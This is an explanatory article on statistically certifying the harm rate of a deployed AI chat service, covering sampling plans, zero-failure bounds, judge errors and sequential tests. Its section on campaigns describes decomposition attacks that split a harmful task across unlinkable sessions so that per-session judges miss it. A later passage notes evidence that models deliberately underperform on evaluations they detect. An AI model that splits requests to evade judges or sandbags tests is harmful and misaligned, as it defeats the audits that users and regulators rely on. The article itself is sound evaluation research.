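# Certifying the harm rate of a deployed AI model when harmful tasks are split across sessions

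## What a harm-rate certificate claims

A harm-rate certificate is a claim that a deployed AI model causes harm less often than some threshold, based on a procedure with a known chance of certifying wrongly. Developers and auditors can use such claims because nobody can read every conversation on a large chat service, and a count of bad answers alone gives a regulator little idea how often the next thousand users will meet one. The statistical methods are about a century old and come from factories, where inspectors examine a few parts to decide whether to accept a batch. The same arithmetic applies to conversations, provided an examiner can tell from a single conversation whether harm occurred in it.

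Consider a chat service that handles 1,000,000 sessions a month. A session is one conversation or one run of an AI agent, and it starts with no memory of any other. The operator sets a threshold of 1 harmful session in 10,000, which amounts to tolerating 100 harmful sessions a month. (Strictly, a rate exactly at the threshold already counts as a failure, so a certificate would claim fewer than 100. The round number is easier to work with.)

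### The five parts of a certificate

Before certifying this service, an auditor has to specify the harm event, the trial unit, the population, the threshold and the allowed chance of false certification.

A harm event is an outcome that a fixed scoring rule counts as harmful. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model and also on the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to attack, and how) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. For example, a rule that counts borderline answers gives a higher rate than one that counts only complete and usable answers, so an auditor who adjusts the rule after seeing the results certifies a different rate from the one originally defined.

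The trial unit is whatever counts once in the denominator. Suppose the million sessions come from 200,000 accounts. The harm rate is 1 in 10,000 per session. Per account, it is 1 in 2,000 if the 100 harmful sessions belong to 100 different accounts, and 1 in 200,000 if they all belong to one. Kaur gives a published example of this problem. In its model card for Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five per prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers cannot work out the rate per response because the card doesn't report how many responses were harmful.

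The population is the set of trial units that the claim covers, such as all sessions in October or all sessions in English. The average harm rate over a population can be much lower than the rate in one part of it. If 10,000 of the million sessions are about medicines, 1 in 100 of those is harmful, and no other session is, the rate for the whole service is 1 in 10,000.

The law gives an auditor little help in choosing the threshold. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find no number for acceptable risk in the EU AI Act, in the AI risk framework of NIST (the US standards institute) or in the Council of Europe's convention on AI. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. Levy and Perl want a competent authority to fix the acceptable failure probability, and the range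 of inputs to which it applies, before anyone tests for compliance. Separating the choice of threshold from the testing seems right, because statistical testing cannot determine whether 100 harmful sessions a month is acceptable. That number might be acceptable for rude replies but surely not for usable help with a weapon.

The allowed chance of false certification limits how likely the auditor is to issue the certificate when the true harm rate is at or above the threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set this up as a hypothesis test in *Noisy but Valid*. The auditor starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the threshold, and certifies only if the data would be sufficiently improbable under that assumption. This caps the probability of a false certification at a chosen level, often 5 percent. The auditor can also make the opposite mistake of withholding a certificate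 from a model that deserves one, and the probability of that mistake is separate. Meeting the cap isn't enough to make a procedure good, because an auditor who never certifies anything also meets it.

A full certificate for the example might read: "Of all sessions in October, fewer than 1 in 10,000 contain a response that the agreed scoring rule labels harmful. The procedure used to certify this has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a service whose rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher."

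### Acceptance sampling

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling for products of the Bell telephone system, and by their own later account the basic concept dates from 1924. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a NIST handbook page, dates the method's first application later, to the American military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Some bullets had to be tested because untested ones might fail in battle, but testing all of them would have left none to ship.

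*A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes an inspector who draws n pieces at random from a lot, which is a batch made under essentially the same conditions. The inspector accepts the lot if at most c of the n pieces are defective, and otherwise inspects every remaining piece. The pair (n, c) is the acceptance sampling plan. In the paper's worked example, each lot holds 1,000 pieces, the buyer's limit is 5 percent defective, and the factory's normal defect rate is 1 percent. The buyer agrees to a 10 percent risk of accepting a lot that is exactly 5 percent defective. For these values, the paper's charts give n = 130 and c = 3, with an average of 164 pieces inspected per lot, including lots inspected in full.

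The 10 percent is the consumer's risk, the chance that the plan passes a lot at the limit of what the buyer will tolerate. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a normal-quality lot, about 4 percent in this example. Both can be read from the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the true share of defectives. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives values for the plan (52, 3), under which an inspector accepts 99.8 percent of lots with 1 percent defective, 93.0 percent of those with 3 percent, 50.2 percent of those with 7 percent and 11.5 percent of those with 12 percent. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, but only full inspection can pass every lot below a threshold and reject every lot above it.

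Fixing the consumer's risk still leaves a choice of plans. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, list several for lots of 1,000 with a limit of 3 percent defective, a usual level of 0.45 percent and a consumer's risk of 10 percent throughout:

| Sample size n | Defects allowed c | Chance that a lot of usual quality fails its sample | Average pieces inspected per lot |
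| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |

In factory inspection, the sampling plan that allows no defects needs the smallest sample but is the most likely to reject a good producer's goods. Likewise, an auditor who insists on a sample with no recorded harm needs the fewest sessions but is the most likely to reject a service that meets its threshold. After a failed sample, a factory inspector can sort the remaining pieces and replace the bad ones, whereas a chat service's operator cannot recall answers that users have already read.

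The two literatures use "Type I error" for different mistakes. In NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, it is the producer's risk, because the null hypothesis is that the lot is good. Feng and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the model is bad, so their Type I error is a false certification, which corresponds to the consumer's risk.

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot, once submitted, passes inspection. A subtler mistake is to read it as the share of accepted lots that are bad. Dodge and Romig note that a buyer would prefer a limit on that share, but they promise only a limit on the consumer's risk, because the share depends on how often the producer submits bad lots, which the inspector may not know. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, 90 of them exactly at the threshold, and has a 10 percent chance of falsely certifying each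 of those 90. About 9 of them will pass. Even if all 10 good models pass too, nearly half of the certificates will be wrong, although the auditor has kept to the stated error rate.

### The binomial model and its conditions

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution. If each trial unit is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a sample of n contains at most c harmful units is

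P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) · pᵈ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c,

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose which d of the n units are harmful. NIST adds that the lot should be very large compared with the sample, so that removing the sample hardly changes what remains. A million sessions satisfy that for a sample of, say, 10,000. Four other conditions are harder to meet in a chat service:

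- The harm rate is constant. A violation: the operator switches to a new model on the 15th, and the auditor's sample comes from the first week.
- The trials are independent. A violation: one user pastes the same prompt into fifty sessions, which then turn out harmful or harmless almost as one.
- The labels are correct. A violation: the judge, the person or model that labels outputs as harmful or not, passes a dangerous answer in a language it handles badly.
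- The sample comes from the population in the claim. A violation: the auditor runs a public list of attack prompts and certifies the harm rate among paying customers.

The constancy assumption allows risk to vary widely between sessions, because a random sample from the whole month still measures the month's average risk correctly. To certify the next month, however, the auditor needs some reason to think that the model and its users will stay the same.

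Correct labels are a bigger demand than they were in a factory. Dodge and Romig assumed an inspection that never overlooks a defect, which is reasonable for a gauge and a metal part. Feng and colleagues work out what happens with a fallible judge. Write TPR for the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and FPR for the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. A true threshold α then corresponds to a flagging rate of

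FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

A judge that catches 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would flag a fraction 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.0001 = 0.010089 of all sessions if the service were exactly at the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Over the month's million sessions, that is about 10,089 flags, compared with about 10,000 if the service caused no harm at all. Chance alone would move such a count by around 100 in either direction, so the auditor could not tell the two cases apart even after running the judge on every session.

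Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's two error rates from a small set of human labels and widen the test's margin to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. They illustrate the method with a threshold of 25 percent and 100 human labels. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 100 sessions would contain a harmful one only about 1 percent of the time, so an auditor would usually have no data for estimating what fraction of harmful sessions the judge catches. The auditor would have to collect harmful examples some other way and assume that the judge catches them at the same rate as harmful sessions in real traffic.

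### Ordinary traffic and determined attackers

A harm rate over ordinary traffic is an average over everyone who uses the service, most of whom want nothing harmful. A success rate against a determined attacker is the share of attacks that reach their goal. The two can differ greatly. Suppose ten people attack the example service in a month, and nine of them get one harmful session each while ordinary users get none. The attackers' success rate is 90 percent, but the harm rate is 9 in 1,000,000. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, so an honest auditor could certify it.

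Part of the difference is in how failures arise. Ordinary users encounter a fault by chance, at about the rate it occurs, while an attacker searches for it and can return to it once it has appeared. The tool behind Levy and Perl's certificate treats failures as random, as aviation does, and they do not claim that it works against hostile actors.

Testing a model on attack prompts does not limit its possible harm rate in deployment unless the auditor can justify an assumption that links the test results to deployment. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of chats. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Zero harm on the benchmarks therefore bounds the harm rate only on prompts of that kind. Kaur notes that the chats represent ordinary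 use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would settle the question.

### Sessions, campaigns and decomposition attacks

A campaign is all the requests that one attacker makes toward one harmful task, across any number of sessions or accounts. Kaur insists on counting a campaign as a single trial when measuring attack success. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, and counting each probe separately would inflate the sample size.

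Campaigns raise a further difficulty when no single session contains the harm, because an evaluator can label every session correctly and still miss the campaign. For example, someone planning a surprise party might order a cake from a baker, borrow chairs from a neighbour and ask a colleague of the guest of honour when he leaves work on Friday. Each errand is ordinary, and none of the three people has any reason to suspect a party, because only the planner knows the whole plan. An inspector who asked of each errand whether it was a surprise party would correctly answer no each time and miss the party.

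A decomposition attack has the same structure with a harmful goal. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define it as splitting a harmful task into individually permissible requests and then combining the answers. They observe that most services judge only the current request. The attacker in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) wants to get as much misuse as possible out of a model without refusal or detection. In that paper's experiments, the split requests stayed hidden from detectors that examine one prompt at a time.

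In the example service, suppose that attackers complete 40 such campaigns in a month, with 25 sessions each. These 1,000 sessions make up 0.1% of the traffic. If each one looks harmless, a rule that scores each session separately records no harm events in them, and the campaigns add nothing to the measured harm rate. The certificate would still be true as worded, since fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions contained a harmful response, but it would not count the 40 completed tasks. To count them, an auditor would need linkage, which is evidence that requests in different sessions or accounts come from the same party. The attackers whom Sun and colleagues study use identities that the service cannot link.

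## A fixed-size test with no recorded harm

Under the strictest acceptance sampling plan, the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance and certifies the model only if no trial produces a harm event. Developers do something similar when they give a model a fixed set of dangerous requests and report that it refused all of them. In July 2026 Kaur audited eight public test suites to see how much can be concluded from such a report. Kaur calculated this from the number of prompts in each suite and an assumed true harm rate, without running any models.

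The suites range from 250 prompts (XSTest) to 2,100 (a Chinese subset of SafetyBench). XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither tests for harmful answers. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same sort of claim.

### How often an unsafe model passes

If each trial is harmful with probability p, it is harmless with probability 1 − p. For independent trials these probabilities multiply, so

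P(no harm in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts gets through all 520 without a harm event with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4 percent. An auditor who certified every clean result against a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would therefore pass this model more often than not. Kaur tabulates the same probability for other sizes and rates:

| True harm rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
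| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Whenever the number of trials equals 1/p, the test records one harm event on average but has about a 36.8 percent chance of recording none.

To limit the chance of false certification to 5 percent, the auditor sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). A threshold of 1 in 100 requires 299 clean trials, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995, which is more than any of the suites contains. For the chat service, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the auditor must draw 29,956 sessions at random from the month's million and find no harm in any of them.

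### The bound that a clean result gives

An auditor with no threshold in mind can instead solve for the harm rate at which a clean result would have a 5 percent chance. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, for a test with no recorded harms. With k recorded harms, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer drops to 5 percent.

Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves, while quicker methods approximate them with a bell curve. The approximation fails here because it estimates the margin of error from the observed rate, and an observed rate of zero gives a margin of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency medicine journal, notes that the common approximate methods do not work for studies with no adverse events, and that such studies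 rarely report an interval.

If a test of 520 prompts records no harms, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. With 2,100 prompts and no harms, the bound falls to 0.14 percent, or about 1 in 701. A two-sided 95 percent interval, like the one for Claude 2, would have an upper end of 0.71 percent for 520 prompts.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answers without a calculator. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, or 0.58 percent for 520 prompts. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in the 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explained that paper again for surgeons during the boom in endoscopic surgery, when some were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations.

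The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Multiplying 0.57 percent by a million sessions gives about 5,700 harmful sessions, which is roughly the worst case consistent with the data and therefore a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general objection that a cautious upper bound can backfire when it is used in a further prediction or decision. The paper recommends that analysts instead state their prior beliefs and carry the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

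Developers often also want to show that a new model causes less harm than the old one, which takes more data than certifying a single model. If the old model's harm rate is 1 percent and the new model's is 0.5 percent, AdvBench's 520 prompts would produce about 5 harms from the old model and 2 or 3 from the new, and either count could easily shift by 2 by chance. Kaur simulated this comparison and found that AdvBench would detect the improvement 22.6 percent of the time, HarmBench, with 400 prompts, 18.7 percent, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, 59.3 percent. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A suite can therefore be too small to rank two models but large enough to certify one of them at a threshold of 1 in 100.

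### What it costs to allow one harmful session

A plan that allows no harm rejects many good services, as the factory tables showed. The auditor can allow one harmful session (c = 1) and keep the 5 percent cap on false certification, but only by drawing a larger sample. At the threshold, the chance of at most one harm is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 0.05 with p = 1 in 10,000 gives n = 47,437, about 58 percent more sessions than before. The binomial formula gives the following for the example service:

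| Harmful sessions allowed | Sessions needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29,956 | 74.1% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 47,437 | 91.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 62,956 | 97.4% | 39.1% |

A service whose harm rate is one tenth of the threshold fails the plan that allows no recorded harm about one time in four. Allowing one harm reduces that to about one time in twelve. A service at half the threshold usually fails under each of the three plans, so an operator who wants a reliable pass needs a harm rate well below the threshold.

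The auditor has to choose the plan before looking at the data. If one harm turns up in a sample of 29,956, the Clopper-Pearson bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and the auditor can no longer certify the model at 1 in 10,000.

### From a clean result to a decision

The 5 percent cap concerns the procedure. A regulator deciding whether to allow a deployment also wants to know how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur answers with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under one of them the harm rate has an elevated value p, and under the other an acceptable value rp, where r is usually one half. For a clean result the ratio is

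Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The odds of the elevated rate after the test are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. With 520 prompts and no recorded harm, Λ is 0.77 for an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lower rate of 1 in 2,000. Someone who began at even odds would then put the probability of the elevated rate at about 44 percent instead of 50 percent, and that change gives little reason to deploy.

How small Λ has to be depends on the stakes. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when the odds of the elevated rate, after the test, are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds times Λ, the test has to achieve

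Λ ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

A regulator who starts at even odds and counts an unsafe deployment as 100 times worse than a delay needs Λ to be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate p is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. For small p, each clean trial lowers ln Λ by about p(1 − r), so a harm ten times rarer needs about ten times as many trials.

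For the example service, this is about three times the 29,956 sessions of the ordinary certificate. After 29,956 clean sessions, Λ is 0.22, and a regulator who began at even odds would still see an 18 percent chance that the service's harm rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. This is well above the 5 percent error rate because a clean sample is unlikely at either harm rate. Its probability is 5 percent at 1 in 10,000 and only 22 percent at 1 in 20,000.

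A developer and a regulator are most likely to dispute the prior odds. Starting from odds of 1 to 9 against the elevated rate, the same regulator would need only about 48,000 clean sessions. The formula shows how many more clean sessions one prior requires than another, but not which prior is right.

Kaur then assumes a limit of 100,000 approximately independent trials. If a clean result only has to halve the odds that the harm rate is elevated, the lowest elevated rate that the test can address is about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that below this rate, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Under the stricter requirement of Λ ≤ 0.01, the boundary rises to about 1 in 10,900, and the example service's elevated rate is only just above it. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a developer with automated testing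 might exceed it.

Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harm. This is less striking than it first sounds, because a model at that rate would be expected to produce about five harms, so both results point towards the lower rate. At 1 in 1,000, a single harm points towards danger instead, and it provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean run. At 1 in 10,000, it provides about 26 times as much.

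Kaur acknowledges that the audit relies on several assumptions. The mathematics dates from 1983, but the harm rates used are only plausible reference points because few have been published for leading models. The trials must also be roughly independent, and prompts written from shared templates are not. A more skilled way of eliciting harm might do better than the 1/p rule. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. To use such a figure, an auditor must measure the procedure's success rate on a model known to be unsafe and estimate it for acceptable models. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the success rate on a known unsafe model.

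### The older result for safety-critical software

Engineers who certify aircraft software face the same arithmetic at far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the same binomial model and considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

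Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that matters for chat services. Testing time depends on the number of inputs, so engineers can test a system quickly if it receives few inputs in service and processes each one fast. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same requirement. They set this case aside because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. A chat model is closer to the exception, since an operator can run thousands of test sessions at once, and 29,956 sessions are only 3 percent of the example service's monthly traffic. But a threshold of one harmful session in a billion would require about 3 billion clean sessions, or 250 years of that traffic.

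Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from an observer's prior belief. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate. In their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. So the observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe roughly that before the test, because the test will add little.

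The same formula approximately holds for sessions. After 29,956 clean sessions, there is an even chance that the next 29,956 will be clean and about a 3 percent chance that the next million will be. A clean test is therefore not evidence that the service causes no harm. These odds are consistent with the certificate, which allows almost 100 harmful sessions in a month.

Neither paper implies a universal limit on what testing can show. British nuclear guidelines of the period did set one, telling assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with similar numbers, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they denied having proposed any, saying that the limit depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation someone can pay for. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra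 Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, though in practice not tightly enough for avionics.

By 2011 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubt is then about the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct, rather than the number of tests. In a test of a chat model, the oracle is the judge.

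### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the judge flags a fraction s of harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and no harmless ones. It then records harm at the rate sp, and the chance of a clean record is (1 − sp)ⁿ. The 95 percent bound applies to sp, so the bound on the harm rate itself is about 3/(ns). If the judge misses half of all harm, 520 clean prompts bound the harm rate at 1.15 percent instead of 0.57 percent. For the example service, a sensitivity of 90 percent raises the requirement from 29,956 clean sessions to 33,285, and 50 percent raises it to 59,914.

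As s approaches zero, the bound becomes useless, whatever the sample size. This happens when a judge reads one session at a time but the harm is spread across a campaign of sessions that each look harmless.

The auditor also needs evidence for s. If the judge catches all of 100 harmful sessions chosen to represent the real ones, the zero-event formula gives a lower bound of 97 percent on its sensitivity. When the auditor relies on two 95 percent bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 10 percent. To keep that chance to 5 percent, the auditor can allow 2.5 percent for each bound, and then needs about 38,300 clean sessions.

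A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 10,000 would raise about three false alarms in a sample of 29,956. Even a service that caused no harm would then have only a 5 percent chance of getting no flags, so a person has to check each one. Few of the flags would be real. *The First Positive*, a paper on testing for rare conditions, gives the example of a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. A false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 reduces the share of positives that are genuine from 100 percent to 4.9 percent, and cutting the test's sensitivity from 100 to 90 percent lowers that share only to 4.5 percent. The false-alarm rate therefore matters most when interpreting a flag, although missed harm is the main concern when there are no flags.

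Feng and colleagues leave the false alarms in and correct for them with the TPR (the sensitivity s) and FPR estimated from the small human-labelled set, which serves as a calibration set. The judge alone labels a much larger set, and the auditor certifies if the share that it flags there is below

α′ − 1.645 · √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ].

α is the threshold, α′ is the flagging rate expected at the threshold, N is the size of the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of false certification. Under the square root, the first term accounts for chance variation in the large set, and the other two account for uncertainty about the judge.

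An example shows which term in the formula matters. Suppose the threshold is 25 percent and the auditor has 10,000 judge-labelled outputs and 100 human-labelled ones, 25 of them harmful. The judge's estimated TPR is 90 percent and its estimated FPR is 10 percent. At the threshold, the judge would flag 30 percent of outputs. The formula lowers the passing mark to 25.0 percent flagged, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 18.8 percent. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model with a true harm rate of 24.1 percent would reach the passing mark. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those error rates the "Oracle Gap". With the 100 human labels alone, the passing mark would be a harm rate of about 17.9 percent, so in this case 10,000 extra labels from a fairly good judge raise it by less than one percentage point.

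Feng and colleagues prove when the judge helps. For large samples, their test is less likely than a test using human labels alone to reject a good model if (TPR − FPR)² exceeds a quantity that depends on the two error rates, the threshold and the true harm rate. For the example service at a true rate of 1 in 20,000, a judge that catches 90 percent of harm meets this condition only if its false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 44,000, which is far lower than 1 percent.

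The guarantee is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes control of false certification in finite samples, but the theorem caps the error at the chosen level plus terms that shrink as one over the square root of each sample size, including the number of harmful outputs in the calibration set. With 25 harmful outputs, one over the square root is 0.2, and the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety data, the method kept errors near 5 percent. The paper notes that its bell-curve approximation may be less precise when failures are rare, and suggests Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future fix.

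### Test prompts and real traffic

All these bounds apply to the source the trials came from. Kaur proves that they do not carry over to deployment without an assumption linking the two. A model might always answer one kind of request harmfully and every other kind safely. If the harmful kind makes up one in a million of the prompts the test draws from but 99 percent of real traffic, a test of 520 prompts will come out clean more than 99.9 percent of the time, while 99 percent of users will get harmful answers. A larger test doesn't remove the problem, because the harmful kind can always be rarer still among test prompts.

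The test can bound the rate of harm in deployment if we assume that no kind of request is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment rate is then at most w times the test rate. With w = 10, a clean run of 520 prompts bounds harm in deployment at 5.7 percent. If the test leaves out a kind of request that occurs in deployment, no finite w satisfies the assumption. Sampling real sessions at random makes w equal to 1 for the month in question, so the example certificate uses the service's own traffic.

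Software engineers had the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another, and that in 1993 nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. Running a second benchmark may not help much. Kaur found that, by two statistical measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as either is from real queries.

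Any assumption about w is unreliable when there is an attacker, who can choose requests after the test is over and concentrate on whatever kind it missed. The model may also behave differently during a test, and Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If the model does behave differently, a prompt's harm rate differs between the test and deployment, so even a test set that matched real traffic would give the wrong bound.

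## A test that stops when the evidence suffices

A fixed-size plan fixes the number of sessions in advance. If many harms turn up early, the rest of the sample is wasted effort. If the sample ends one harm over the limit, the auditor cannot add sessions to get a clearer result. In a sequential test, the auditor updates a measure of the evidence after scoring each session and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald published the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945.

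### Two rates and two boundaries

Wald's test compares two harm rates. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calls them the reference rate, p₀, and the excluded rate, q. The excluded rate is the threshold the certificate has to rule out. The reference rate is a lower rate at which the auditor wants a good chance of certifying. For the example service, let q be 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) and p₀ be 0.00005 (1 in 20,000).

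The test tracks the probability of everything observed so far at the reference rate p₀, divided by its probability at the excluded rate q. This ratio starts at 1. Each harmless session multiplies it by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q), or about 1.00005, and each harmful session multiplies it by p₀/q, or one half.

The auditor then chooses two error probabilities, which set two boundaries for the ratio. With a 5 percent chance of certifying a model whose harm rate is the excluded rate, and a 5 percent chance of withholding a certificate from a model at the reference rate, Wald's approximate boundaries are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. The auditor certifies when the ratio reaches 19, stops without certifying when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise scores another session. Five harms in the first 10,000 sessions would end the test without a certificate.

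A fixed-size plan with the same two error probabilities needs about 314,000 sessions and allows 22 harms. At the reference rate, Wald's test needs about 173,000 on average, or 45 percent fewer. Hardly any improvement on that is possible. Singh quotes a classical lower bound on the average number of sessions, N, for any procedure that certifies with probability at least 1 − γ at the reference rate and at most β at the excluded rate:

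E[N] ≥ [(1 − γ) ln((1 − γ)/β) + γ ln(γ/(1 − β))] / [p₀ ln(p₀/q) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − q))].

With both errors at 5 percent, the numerator is 2.65. The denominator, which is the average evidence per session at the reference rate on a logarithmic scale, is 0.0000153. The bound grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the bound. In one of Singh's robot simulations, separating a rate of 45 percent from one of 46 percent would take about 22,942 trials on average, and the experiment had 40.

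### The certificate for the example service

Singh's certificate keeps only the upper boundary and sets it at 1/β, which is 20 for a 5 percent cap on false certification. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each harmless session adds a = ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − q)], or about 0.00005, and each harmful one subtracts b = ln(q/p₀), or 0.693. The auditor certifies when the total reaches ln 20, or 2.996.

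The test therefore certifies the model after about 59,900 sessions (2.996/0.00005) if the stream contains no harm. Each harm adds about 13,900 sessions (0.693/0.00005), so certification takes about 73,800 sessions with one harm.

The zero-failure plan needs only 29,956 clean sessions for the same threshold and the same 5 percent. It uses only the probability of a clean record at the excluded rate, whereas the sequential test compares that with the probability at the reference rate. After 59,900 clean sessions, the probability of a clean record is 0.25 percent at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 5 percent at 1 in 20,000, a ratio of 20. If the auditor sets the reference rate to zero, the rate of a service that never causes harm, the sequential test becomes the zero-failure plan. It then certifies after 29,956 clean sessions, but a single harm permanently reduces the ratio to zero.

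The extra sessions allow the test to continue after a harm. A service with a true harm rate of 1 in 20,000 passes the zero-failure plan 22 percent of the time. If its sessions are independent, it is certain to pass the sequential test eventually. Half of such tests finish within about 157,000 sessions, and the average length is about 195,000. About one in seven takes more than the 314,000 sessions of the fixed-size plan, so an auditor with a firm budget may still prefer to fix the number of sessions in advance.

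A service whose harm rate is constant and below a/(a + b) will eventually get a certificate. For the example service, this limit is about 72 harmful sessions in a million. At rates between 72 and 100 in a million, whether it gets a certificate depends on chance.

With a lower reference rate, a stream with no harms needs fewer sessions to certify, but each harm adds more sessions to the test. With p₀ at 1 in 100,000, a stream with no harms certifies after about 33,300 sessions, but each harm adds about 25,600 more, and a service with a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 may never pass. The auditor has to choose the reference rate before seeing the data.

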